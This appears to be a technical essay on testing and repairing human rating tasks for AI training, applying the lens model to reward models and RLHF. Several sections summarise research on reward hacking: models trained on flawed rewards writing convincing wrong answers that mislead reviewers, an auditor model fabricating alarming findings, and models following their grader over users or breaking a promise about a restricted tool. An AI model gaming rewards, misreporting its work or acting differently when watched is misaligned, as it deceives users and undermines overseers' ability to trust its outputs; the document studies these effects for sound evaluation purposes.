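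To test whether the three outlooks explain the other scores, researchers would need more psychiatrists, several for each outlook, who state their views before they start. Researchers could then check whether those views predict the scores, and fit a rule to each person's judgments. People recognise their own rules better than they describe them. In one study that Doherty and colleagues recount, seven of 11 accounting students picked out the rule fitted to their own judgments of job offers from a set of 40 rules. If psychiatrists could do the same, that would be better evidence of a coherent outlook than an interview alone. For disputes about what helps patients, researchers would also need to follow what users did next.

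Until such data exist, developers still have to decide how to handle conflicting scores, and they usually average them. An average can still be a good label when it matches no rater's score. If raters are aiming at the same standard and make independent errors, the average is usually more accurate than a typical rater's score. If one rater is always a point harsher than another, averaging their scores preserves any ranking they share. The average can also be more coherent than the individual judgments. When 16 managers at an insurance company judged job applicants, a linear rule predicted their average judgment better than it predicted any one manager's.

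Averaging goes wrong when raters apply different standards and the average score describes something none of them saw. Suppose Psychiatrists A and B give a reply a 4 for boundaries because it refers the user to a doctor, and C gives it a 2 because it contains no disclaimer. The average is 3.3, which is closest to a 3, and the scoring guide defines a 3 as a slightly too directive reply with a partial disclaimer. But all three psychiatrists could see that the reply had no disclaimer, and none of them thought it deserved a 3.

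## What training does with raters' errors

Averaging combines many ratings of an answer into one score. A reward model also scores answers that nobody has rated. This process removes some of the raters' errors but not others. Training a language model on the resulting scores can then produce answers that the same raters judge less accurately than before.

### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

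Psychologists were replacing judges with models long before reward models existed. In bootstrapping, a researcher fits a regression to a judge's past decisions, then uses its predictions for new cases instead of the judge's decisions. (This is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name.) Karelaia and Hogarth cite early work on the method by Goldberg in 1970 and Dawes in 1971. The regression is fitted without the right answers, but it can still be more accurate than the judge because it applies the judge's rule the same way every time.

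The lens model gives the size of the gain. The criterion equals its best linear prediction from the cues plus an error unrelated to them. The regression's output, $\hat Y_s$, is a weighted sum of the same cues, so it can correlate with the criterion only through that best prediction:

$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat Y_s, Y_e) = G\,R_e$$

Across Karelaia and Hogarth's 259 task environments, this product averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges. Under the earlier conversion to paired choices, that is 72% of pairs right instead of 69%. The models did better than the judges in every category of task. However, the 0.64 was calculated from cases the researchers already had, and Karelaia and Hogarth point out that only new cases can properly test such a model.

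A model of a judge also throws away whatever the judge knows that the linear rule leaves out. Comparing $G R_e$ with the full lens model equation shows that the model wins only if

$$C < \frac{G R_e}{\sqrt{1-R_e^2}}\sqrt{\frac{1-R_s}{1+R_s}}$$

With the average values for all tasks, a judge would need a residual agreement ($C$) of about 0.35 to beat their own model, but the actual average was 0.05. For experts, the threshold falls to about 0.23, and their average $C$ was 0.17. Multiplying the experts' average $G$ and $R_e$ gives their models an achievement of 0.50, barely above the experts' own 0.49. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that models had a smaller advantage when judges were experienced and when they had to work out the cues themselves. Both conditions apply to a pharmacist reading a chatbot's answer.

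### How a reward model differs

Like bootstrapping, reward modeling learns from raters' judgments rather than from correct answers. But a reward model is a neural network that reads the whole text, so it can learn nonlinear relationships and cues that no researcher listed.

A reward model could preserve some of the knowledge that a linear model of the rater discards. In the invented Task C, raters judge back-pain advice from weak clues. If $C$ is 0.13, the average for judges who identify their own cues, a rater is right on about 60% of pairs and a linear model of that rater on only 59%. The linear model loses more accuracy by leaving out uncoded cues than it gains by removing the rater's inconsistency. A reward model might detect those cues and keep the advantage, but it might equally detect an uncoded habit, such as a liking for answers that open with a compliment.

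Reward models also usually learn from many raters at once. Suppose that each rater's rule matches the best rule at $G$, that any two raters' rules correlate at $G_{12}$, and that all the rules' predictions vary equally. The average rule of a very large group then has a matching of

$$G_{\text{pool}} = \frac{G}{\sqrt{G_{12}}}$$

If $G$ is 0.7 and $G_{12}$ is 0.49, the raters' mistakes in weighting are unrelated and pooling removes them completely. If $G$ is still 0.7 but $G_{12}$ is 0.81, pooling raises matching only to 0.78. If all the raters use the same rule, matching stays at 0.7 however many raters the developer hires.

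A real reward model will fall short of these limits because it learns from a finite number of choices. With too few labels, it can fit chance patterns in the sample that don't reflect raters' preferences.

### Random and systematic errors

A reward model that perfectly learned the raters' shared rule in the three invented tasks would remove only their inconsistency. With $C$ at zero, it would beat a single rater by about eight percentage points in Task A, but by only about one in Task C and in Task B, where raters use the wrong cues. Collecting more labels brings the model closer to this limit but not past it.

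The Bradley–Terry formula shows why random errors do limited damage. If raters would choose A with probability $p$, and a fraction $\epsilon$ of their choices flip at random, the recorded share for A is

$$p' = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,p$$

With $p$ at 80% and a fifth of the choices flipped, A still wins 68% of the time. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still has the higher score, as it would for any $\epsilon$ below one half. When two answers have nearly equal appeal, the developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels at this flip rate to get the same precision.

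Random errors do more harm when they are more common on some prompts than on others. If tired raters click almost at random on long technical answers, the reward model will learn smaller score gaps between good and bad technical answers than between good and bad small talk. Training will then reward the language model more for improving its small talk than its technical answers.

Unlike random errors, systematic errors can teach a reward model the wrong order. Suppose a developer has two large sets of coding comparisons, each with 20% of the labels wrong. In one set the errors are random. In the other, raters are wrong on every pair where the failing code has the longer explanation and right on all the rest. A flexible reward model could learn the true order from the first set, but it would match only 80% of new ratings of the same kind because the other 20% would be wrong. From the second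 set it would learn the raters' mistake, so it would match every new rating and be right on only 80% of pairs. A developer who chose the model that better predicted new ratings would therefore choose the less accurate one.

If safety is the criterion, the LMArena votes against refusals are systematic errors. The reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on them did worse than chance on safety questions. Random errors can lower a model's accuracy towards chance, but not reliably below it. Correcting at most 1,000 pairs raised the model's accuracy well above chance, so a fairly small set of consistent votes had caused much of its poor performance.

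*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which other researchers trained a reward model on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The language model they trained with it wrote longer but worse answers. Neither experiment added the same amount of random error for comparison, so the contrast between the two kinds of error rests mainly on the arithmetic.

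### How selection weakens a cue

A reward model helps determine which answers raters will see next. As those answers change, the cues raters rely on may stop predicting quality, even if the same raters keep applying the same rule.

In an invented example, a language model attempts 100 programming problems, half within its ability and half beyond it. On the easier half, 40% of its programs work. On the harder half, none work, but 10% pass the few simple tests a rater would run. All other programs fail those tests. Raters approve any program that passes, and the reward model has learned to do the same.

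Now suppose that each round of training multiplies the odds of a passing program by six on every problem.

| Rounds of training | Programs that work | Programs that fail but pass the simple tests | Programs that fail the simple tests | Correlation between passing and working | Raters' verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 75 | 0.87 | 95% |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.67 | 80% |
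| 2 | 48 | 40 | 12 | 0.35 | 60% |

At first, passing the tests is an excellent cue. On the easier problems, the model passes by writing programs that work, so training on the cue improves its programs. On the harder problems, it has no working programs to reinforce, so training rewards only programs that pass without working. By the second round, the model has almost no easier problems left to improve on, and most of the additional passes are false. The correlation in the table is $R_e$ for a rater who has only this cue. It falls by more than half, although the model now solves more than twice as many problems as at the start.

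The change in any such feature follows a formula that Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived for training and recognised as the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be how much of a trait an output has, $T$ the average of $s$ over everything the model writes, and $\omega$ the factor by which one update multiplies an output's probability. For traits of the text itself,

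$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A trait becomes more common if the outputs that have it gain probability, whatever the reason. In the example, programs that falsely pass start at 5% of the total and become four times as likely in the first round. The covariance is $4 \times 0.05 - 0.05 = 0.15$, so their share rises to 20%. This kind of reweighting could not have made such programs more common if the model had never written one.

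Soubki and colleagues tested the formula by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from a user. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, and the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right. They measured how much the model was swayed by wrong suggestions on new questions. By the end of training, models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. The formula closely tracked how the influence of wrong suggestions changed during training.

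A program checked every answer in that experiment, so there were no rater errors. Following the suggestion was a good way to get correct answers during training. Correcting every rater error would therefore not guarantee that a model learns to do what the labels were meant to reward.

Cues can also lose their value when the judge is another AI system. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to audit other models for hidden bad behaviour. When the judge scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions it had not established. Alarming findings are a reasonable sign of a good audit until the auditor is rewarded for producing them. Having the judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, but Rosu and Wang still had to include models with no planted bad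 behaviour to keep false alarms rare.

### The same raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues measured how such training affects human judgment, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model read a passage from QuALITY, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem from a coding benchmark.

For the reading task, the researchers trained two versions of the model, one with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. Because they had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model for the coding task, they watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

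That reward is a single-cue model of the judge, and it predicted human verdicts well. It correlated with them at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between actual correctness and human verdicts (0.49). The reward matched human approval more closely than it matched correctness.

The researchers then recruited 35 people to check the reading answers and ten students to check the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output came from before or after training.

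| Task and source of the reward | Change in share approved | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

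After training, people approved more of the outputs, though they were hardly more correct. In the first setup, people's verdicts became less accurate than a coin toss.

The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from training removing the easy mistakes and leaving the difficult ones. The reading task had only two options, so the model must have chosen the same wrong answer both times and changed only its argument.

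Wen and colleagues compared the model's outputs before and after training. The untrained model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were also harder to read, which made people more dependent on tests, and some passed every test the students wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it usually failed the first test a student tried.

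The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Wen and colleagues did not fit a lens model, but the natural reading is that the students kept using much the same cues, and those cues now predicted correctness less well.

A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness, the model improved at the task, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem seems to have come more from the flawed reward than from reinforcement learning itself. Developers may not notice the problem by looking at a few outputs, since the errors can mislead them too. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had found deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on these errors.

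The percentages from this experiment can't be carried over to current systems. The models date from 2023 and had about seven billion parameters, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The programming model also learned from a hand-built rule, which is cruder than most reward models. The experiment is still direct evidence that ordinary training can make people worse at judging a model's work.

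### Models that respond to their grader

Trial and error was enough to produce Wen and colleagues' results, so the model didn't need any information about its raters. A more capable model could get such results more directly by working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader or its user by changing its beliefs about what each prefers. They trained one copy of the model on invented articles and papers describing graders that reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents describing the reverse. The first copy should write more list comprehensions than the second if the model follows the grader, and fewer if it follows the user.

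*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader on some, but not all, coding and alignment tasks. The differences stayed small when the documents instead set users against developers or the law.

Honesty showed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish the task without that tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completion, while the early version's behaviour depended on this much less.

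To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. The gap between the two copies was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. *Physics of RL* suggests a possible explanation for such differences. In its mathematical toy model, reasoning about reward is more likely to become dominant when training covers more varied tasks, because the same reasoning works in all of them. A model trained on a narrower range might instead learn separate habits for each task.

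Researchers are beginning to measure these pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for calculating which parts of training make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help developers find and change what makes bad traits spread.

The graders in the o3 study were automated, so applying the result to human raters is an inference. If it carries over, a cue could lose its value much faster than in the table of invented programs. A model that had read a company's rating guide, or had correctly guessed what raters like, could produce the favoured features without many rounds of trial and error. It could also behave well when it expected a person to rate its output and differently elsewhere. Even accurate ratings would then be weak evidence about its other work.

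### Why a reliability estimate expires

Raters' measured accuracy can fall even when no individual error becomes harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument is about AI-written research and they don't test it with an experiment, but simple arithmetic shows how it could work.

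Suppose a model makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 82% overall. If training removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, 9 obvious and 9 subtle errors remain, and reviewers catch half of them. After another round, about nine errors remain, nearly all subtle, and reviewers catch 18%. The model has improved greatly and the reviewers are as skilled as before, but a developer who still assumed that they catch 82% of errors would be far too confident in any output that passed review.

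In Wen and colleagues' study, students judged 69% of the programs correctly before the model's training and 54% afterward. A developer who relied on the earlier figure to interpret the students' approvals after training would have trusted them too much.

Statistics that compare raters only with themselves or each other may not show that accuracy is falling. In the invented programming example, two raters who approve any program that passes the simple tests agree with each other at every stage, and each would give the same verdict if shown the same program again, even as their accuracy falls from 95% to 60%.

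Estimates go out of date at different rates. Wen and colleagues measured only the start and end of training, so their results don't give a rate of decline. The penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point should slow the decline, but it should also slow improvement. A reward that tracks the criterion closely should help too, as it did when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness. Without new measurements, though, a developer cannot tell how much of the original accuracy is left, because training has changed the model whose outputs were used for the estimate.

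## How to test a rating task before relying on it

Training changes the outputs raters see, so a developer has to measure the raters' accuracy on the current model's outputs. A full test compares ratings with trustworthy answers on a sample of items, then uses the lens model to identify which part of the judgment fails. Developers can run simpler checks on tasks without trustworthy answers, but these establish much less.

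### The procedure

1. Name the criterion. Before anyone rates anything, write down what makes a rating right and how accurate the ratings need to be. Ask a few raters to explain the question in their own words, since raters can interpret it differently and still be consistent.
2. Draw the items from real use. Brunswik called this representative design. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe it as sampling cases at random from the environment or creating cases that preserve its properties. For a chatbot, this means current answers to real requests, on the screen and with the time limit that raters normally have.
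3. Obtain criterion values for the sample by a slower and better method, such as running the code or waiting for the outcome. Have a second person check some items independently, to see how reliable these values are.
4. Repeat some items days or weeks later without telling the raters. In paired comparisons, swap the sides.
5. Code the cues. Include features that ought to matter as well as features that might sway raters, and give the job to someone who sees neither the ratings nor the criterion values.
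6. Fit one regression to the criterion and one to each rater's judgments, using the same items and cues. Check both on items left out of the fit.
7. Calculate $R_e$, $R_s$, $G$, $C$ and the constant bias, which is the average rating minus the average criterion value. Give each an interval.
8. Find the failing part by working out how much achievement would rise if each part in turn were perfect.

The second step follows a rule from a Brunswik Society essay (2022) that results generalise only to the circumstances or objects that the researcher sampled. This rule is hard to follow when harmful outputs are rare, because a random sample may contain hardly any. A team can include extra harmful outputs, but must then weight the harmful and harmless groups by their shares in real use. Suppose a rater flags 90% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones. In a sample that is half harmful, the correlation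 between flags and truth is 0.80. If only 5% of outputs are harmful in real use, the correlation there is 0.50, and about two-thirds of the flagged outputs are harmless.

A rater's achievement also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. Under the usual assumptions of linear regression, a rater with an achievement of 0.60 on all answers would reach only 0.35 on a set whose quality varied half as much. Adding terrible answers until quality varied twice as much as in the original set would raise achievement to 0.83. If raters will mostly compare two good answers from the same model, the test should consist of such pairs.

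### An invented pilot

Suppose a company's chatbot tells customers how to do things in its accounting software. Raters read each answer for five minutes and estimate what percentage of its steps will work. A tester then spends 45 minutes carrying out the steps, and the percentage that work is the criterion.

The team draws 200 answers at random from last month's conversations, and a tester spends 150 hours testing them. A second tester repeats the tests on 40 of the answers, and the two sets of results correlate at 0.90. If the testers' errors are random, no other measure can correlate with one tester's results above $\sqrt{0.90}$, or about 0.95. Each rater scores all 200 answers, then scores 40 of them again two weeks later, which takes 20 hours in total.

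The team codes five cues, which we assume are almost uncorrelated. The weights below are for one rater. Each weight shows how many standard deviations the criterion or the rating changes when the cue rises by one standard deviation.

| Cue | Weight for the criterion | Weight for the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Menu names match the current version | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Answer fits the customer's type of account | 0.35 | 0.25 |
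| Length | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Numbered steps and bold text | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Link to a help page | 0.00 | 0.30 |

These weights give the following results, with approximate intervals. In a real pilot, the team would compute the interval for $G$ by resampling the answers many times and repeating the whole analysis each time.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
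| Environmental predictability, $R_e$ | 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.76 |
| Rater consistency, $R_s$ | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Matching, $G$ | 0.50 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Residual agreement, $C$ | 0.05 | −0.09 to 0.19 |
| Repeat reliability, 40 answers | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| Constant bias | +12 points | +9 to +15 points |

The rater's main problem is probably matching. Perfect matching would raise achievement from 0.30 to about 0.58, compared with 0.40 for perfect evidence and 0.35 for perfect consistency. Matching is poor because the rater gives more weight to formatting than to whether the menus exist. But if $G$ were 0.7, the top of its interval, better evidence would help as much as better matching.

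The repeated answers show whether the team has missed a cue that the rater uses. A repeat reliability of 0.70 caps $R_s$ at about 0.84. The estimate of 0.80 is close to that, so the five cues account for nearly all the consistent variation in the rater's scores. The cues predict the criterion less completely, at 0.70 against a limit of 0.95. Either the answers contain evidence that nobody coded, or the text doesn't show which steps will fail. To find out, the team could ask a specialist to read some answers closely without trying the steps. If the specialist did clearly better than 0.70, the text contains evidence that the five cues miss.

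Because of the constant bias, the rater expects 82% of steps to work when only 70% do. This would matter if the company published every answer rated above 80%.

With a pilot of only 50 answers, the interval for achievement would have run from 0.02 to 0.53, too wide to tell a useless rater from one about as good as the average judge in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis. Hiring more raters to score the same 50 answers would average out the raters' inconsistency, but it wouldn't reduce the chance variation in which answers the team drew.

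Small samples also make regressions look better than they are. To check for this, the team splits the 200 answers into ten groups and predicts each group using rules fitted to the other nine. In the pilot, $R_e$ would fall only from 0.70 to about 0.68 and $R_s$ from 0.80 to 0.79. With 30 answers, a true $R_e$ of 0.70 would typically look like 0.76, but the fitted rule would reach only 0.65 on new answers. The lens model equation doesn't hold exactly for these predictions, so the team should use the full sample for the decomposition and the predictions to judge how far to trust it.

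A small sample can also hide a cue that the rater does use. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) gives an example with six cues and 30 cases in which one cue's weight of 0.295 was not statistically significant. If that were the true weight, a study of the same size would detect it only 42% of the time. The paper also reanalyses a study of seven livestock judges, who appeared to use about ten cues when they judged 128 written descriptions of pigs but only one when they judged eight photographs twice. Many of the cues had stronger effects with the photographs, but there were too few ratings for those effects to reach significance. In our pilot, the weight of −0.10 for length has an interval from about −0.20 to zero, so the team can be confident that the rater's weight of 0.40 is too high, but it can't tell whether length is harmless or a mild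 warning sign.

### Nurses judging which patients will get worse

Yang and colleagues carried out most of these steps with 34 experienced nurses and 63 students. They drew patients from the records of 673 emergency admissions to a British hospital. The criterion, also taken from these records, was whether the patient later died, needed resuscitation, or went into intensive or high-dependency care. The nurses judged 20 patients, half of them at risk, and saw five of the 20 a second time. They worked first from written descriptions and then, about a week later, with a computerised mannequin.

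| Average for the nurses | Written descriptions | Mannequin |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Matching, $G$ | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Fit of the nurse's own rule (stands in for $R_s$) | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Correlation between repeated judgments | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Predictability was 0.74 in both settings because the patients were the same. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower achievement with the mannequin to a drop in matching ($G$), although that drop was of borderline significance ($p = 0.051$). Experienced nurses and students both averaged 0.55 on paper and 0.50 with the mannequin.

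The analysis could not show why matching fell. Nurses might have missed some of the mannequin's signs or combined them less well. *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* separates these two errors, but doing so requires extra data. A rating team can collect it by asking raters, on some items, to give a score and also report the cues, such as whether the menu names are current.

The study also shows how overfitting can hide inconsistency. For more than half the nurses, a rule with up to four cues reproduced all 20 yes-or-no answers almost perfectly. But repeated judgments correlated at 0.78, which limits a typical nurse's true consistency to about 0.88. The regressions must therefore have fitted some answers that the nurses would not have repeated.

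Overlapping cues made the problem worse. The other four signs together predicted 82% of the variation in patients' level of consciousness. In a linear regression, that makes the uncertainty in the weight for consciousness about 2.4 times as large as it would be if the signs were unrelated. Offsetting this would take between five and six times as many patients. Yang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of five to ten cases per cue, but note that it was meant for linear regression, not for yes-or-no judgments with overlapping cues. Leaving consciousness out made the other weights more stable, but attributed its effect to those cues. A rating team with this problem can merge overlapping cues, such as length and number of headings, into one. Inventing items whose cues don't overlap would make the weights easier to estimate, but the items would no longer represent real use.

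Yang and Thompson (2016), in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, used simple correlations instead of the regressions. They correlated each sign with the nurses' judgments and with the outcome, then converted each set of correlations into shares that add up to 1. In the paper-based cases, nurses gave temperature a share of 0.15, but its share for the outcome was 0.05. The nurses gave too little weight to consciousness (0.25 against 0.30) and respiration rate (0.28 against 0.32).

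These comparisons are less certain than they look, because the significance tests allow for differences among the 97 nurses but treat the outcome's shares as exact, even though they come from very few patients. With 20 patients, a sign unrelated to the outcome could easily have a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 with it by chance. The criterion side of a lens model requires no raters, so a team with outcomes for 673 cases can use all 673 to learn which cues matter, even if its raters judge only a few.

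### Comparing language models with organisations

A workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning applies the lens model to AI judges. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, ask whether a language model weighs the facts of a case as an organisation has done in the past. Their method, called CALM, fits one logistic regression to the organisation's decisions and another to the model's decisions, using the same cues. It then compares the two sets of weights by the cosine of the angle between them:

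$$\cos\theta = \frac{\beta_{\text{org}} \cdot \beta_{\text{LLM}}}{\lVert \beta_{\text{org}} \rVert \, \lVert \beta_{\text{LLM}} \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they tend to oppose each other.

The first test used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, each described by 45 yes-or-no cues. Across ten models, the cosine ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and models with higher cosines matched more of the court's decisions. Telling GPT-5.4-nano which cues the court weighted heavily raised its cosine by 0.91.

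The second test used German consumer credit ratings and went much worse. Five models had cosines between −0.25 and 0.06 and matched 44% to 54% of the ratings, while a regression matched 71.5%. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet their accuracy was similar (52.5% and 48.3%). Such a large difference in approval rates is a good reason to record constant bias along with accuracy.

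CALM's main gap as a way to test a rating task is that its criterion is what the organisation decided, which may have been wrong. Weller and Barkett point out that the credit ratings gave weight to applicants' sex and foreign-worker status, so closer alignment is not always desirable. A rating team that used its own past labels as the criterion would have the same problem, and could end up measuring how closely new raters reproduce old mistakes.

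The cosine is also not the same as $G$. In the earlier example, only test results matter, the rater looks only at length, and the two cues correlate at 0.9, so $G$ is 0.9 but the cosine is 0. The cosine shows whether the rules differ, and $G$ shows how much that difference lowers accuracy on the current items. Neither measures how consistently a judge applies a rule, and the study did not have the models judge the same cases again under the same instructions.

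Another weakness of the court study is that GPT-5.4-mini coded the 45 cues and was also one of the ten models tested. It had the highest cosine, narrowly ahead of Grok 4.1 Fast. Its lead may be a coincidence, but an independent coder would remove the doubt. To adapt CALM, a team would replace past decisions with criterion values and language models with human raters, then add repeated items.

### Checks that need no answer key

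Criterion values are often unavailable or arrive too late. Several checks work without them, but each is better at exposing bad ratings than at confirming good ones. The last column of the table shows the result each check would give for the raters in the invented Task B, who judge code by its explanation and are right on only 55% of pairs.

| Check | What a bad result rules out | Result for the Task B raters |
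|---|---|---|
| Repeat some items | Achievement above the square root of the repeat correlation | Pass, because they apply the wrong rule steadily |
| Compare raters with one another | High accuracy for all of them | Pass, with 80% agreement |
| Divide discrimination by inconsistency | Reliable judgment of differences among these items | Pass, with a score of 9.5 |
| Plant errors | Reliable detection of errors like those planted | Pass if the errors are in the explanation, probably fail if they are in the code |
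| Make items harder or easier | Proper use of the feature that changed | Fail if the team hides the test report and notices that ratings stay the same |

The third check is an index that the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed in 2003 for work such as film reviewing, where there are no agreed answers. A good judge should respond differently to different cases and similarly to the same case, so the index divides one kind of variation by the other:

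$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{mean square between items}}{\text{mean square between repeats of the same item}}$$

When each item appears twice, the index equals $(1+r)/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the intraclass correlation between the two rounds. It is therefore just repeat reliability on a different scale. The raters in Task A are right on 72% of pairs but score 4.6, about half the score of the much less accurate raters in Task B.

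The index has tracked accuracy reasonably well on tasks with right answers. Twenty students did sums in their heads, and their ranking on the index correlated at 0.46 with their ranking on accuracy. For 12 golfers putting at a target, the correlation was 0.68, although the index used only how far the ball rolled. But the students and golfers knew what they were trying to do. Raters may not know which features matter, and they score just as high on the index if they consistently judge the wrong one. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer whose reasoning about the stars is perfectly consistent but has no connection with what happens.

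Statistical methods that estimate accuracy from agreement have a similar weakness, because they all need an assumption about how the raters' errors are related. Lehner's *Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings* uses agreement among experts to estimate their accuracy, then estimates the probability that each answer is right. If a team assumed that the Task B raters were equally accurate and made independent errors, it would infer from their 80% agreement that each was right 89% of the time.

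Planted errors avoid this weakness because the team knows where the errors are. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 educational videos on ten qualities. They then saw an AI judge's scores and said how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed some of these scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the raters that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors.

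The experts rejected 44% of the 26 valid planted scores, including 29% of those two points off and 55% of those four points off. They also rejected 10% of the scores that were about right. This rate is worth recording because a rater who rejects everything catches every planted error. The experts often noticed an error without changing their own scores. They changed their scores in 21% of cases with planted errors and 17% of cases with correct scores. A team should therefore check the rating that would enter its training data as well as whether the rater noticed a problem.

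One biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division, an error nobody had planted. The AI judge caught it, but all 12 experts missed it, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge. Dong and colleagues kept a planted error only if someone could verify it from the video alone, so they would have screened out an error like this one. The 44% therefore probably overstates how often these experts would catch mistakes that require outside knowledge. Teams can make the test harder by planting real errors that earlier raters missed but slower checks later found.

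A related check uses pairs of items whose correct order is known. A team can take a working answer, break one step, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether raters score the broken version lower. Ghafouri and colleagues did something similar with four pairs of existing requests, judging one request in each pair to be more harmful. In 7.9% of 392 comparisons, a rater's scores differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction. That rate is low, but the expected order came from the researchers' own view of harm, so the check depends on that view being right.

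A less direct test is to make the items harder and see whether the Weiss–Shanteau index falls, as it should if it measures skill. It fell in simulated air traffic control as the number of planes rose, but it did not reliably fall in the mental arithmetic experiment as the sums got harder. So a drop suggests that raters find the task hard to judge, but a steady score doesn't show that they are judging it well.

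The checks that can expose the Task B raters all require knowing something about what makes code good. The team would think to hide the test report only if it knew the report mattered, and it can plant a faulty line of code only if it knows the line is wrong. Without that knowledge, a team can still discover that its raters are unreliable, but it can't confirm that their judgments are correct.

### When to test again

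Raters need a new test whenever the model, the instructions, the rating screen, the time limit or the mix of requests changes substantially. Each round of training the model on the ratings counts as a change of model.

A retest can be smaller than the first test if it separates changes in the raters from changes in the outputs. In the accounting example, raters would score 40 of the old answers again, along with 50 new ones that a tester had checked. If they score the old answers as before, they are probably still using the same rule. The team applies the original criterion weights to the new answers without refitting them. If those weights no longer predict which steps work, the cues have become less informative.

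A retest with fifty new answers takes a tester about 38 hours and can reliably detect only a large change. If the correlation between the old rule's predictions and the criterion fell from 0.68 to 0.40, the retest would detect the drop about 70% of the time. It would detect a fall to 0.60 only about 13% of the time. A team can combine the results of several small retests to detect a slow decline, as long as it keeps the criterion and the coding of the cues the same.

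## Ways to repair a rating task that fails

Once a test shows which part of a judgment is weak, a developer can rule out most repairs. The rater in the accounting-software pilot gave too much weight to formatting, so averaging that rater's scores with those of colleagues who had the same habit would barely have helped. Researchers who propose remedies have rarely measured the parts separately, so which part of the lens model a remedy improves must usually be inferred from their results.

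### Supplying evidence or replacing the judgment

When raters lack evidence, a developer can attach sources, show complete logs, run tests or delay the rating until the outcome is known. The form of the evidence may have little effect on accuracy. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers, 70% of them correct, using either the source document, selected passages or supporting text from a language model. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups, but those given the model's text accepted more of the answers.

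A check can also replace the rater's judgment entirely. In mathematics, for example, an author can write a theorem and its proof as code for a proof assistant such as Lean, which accepts the proof only if every step follows.

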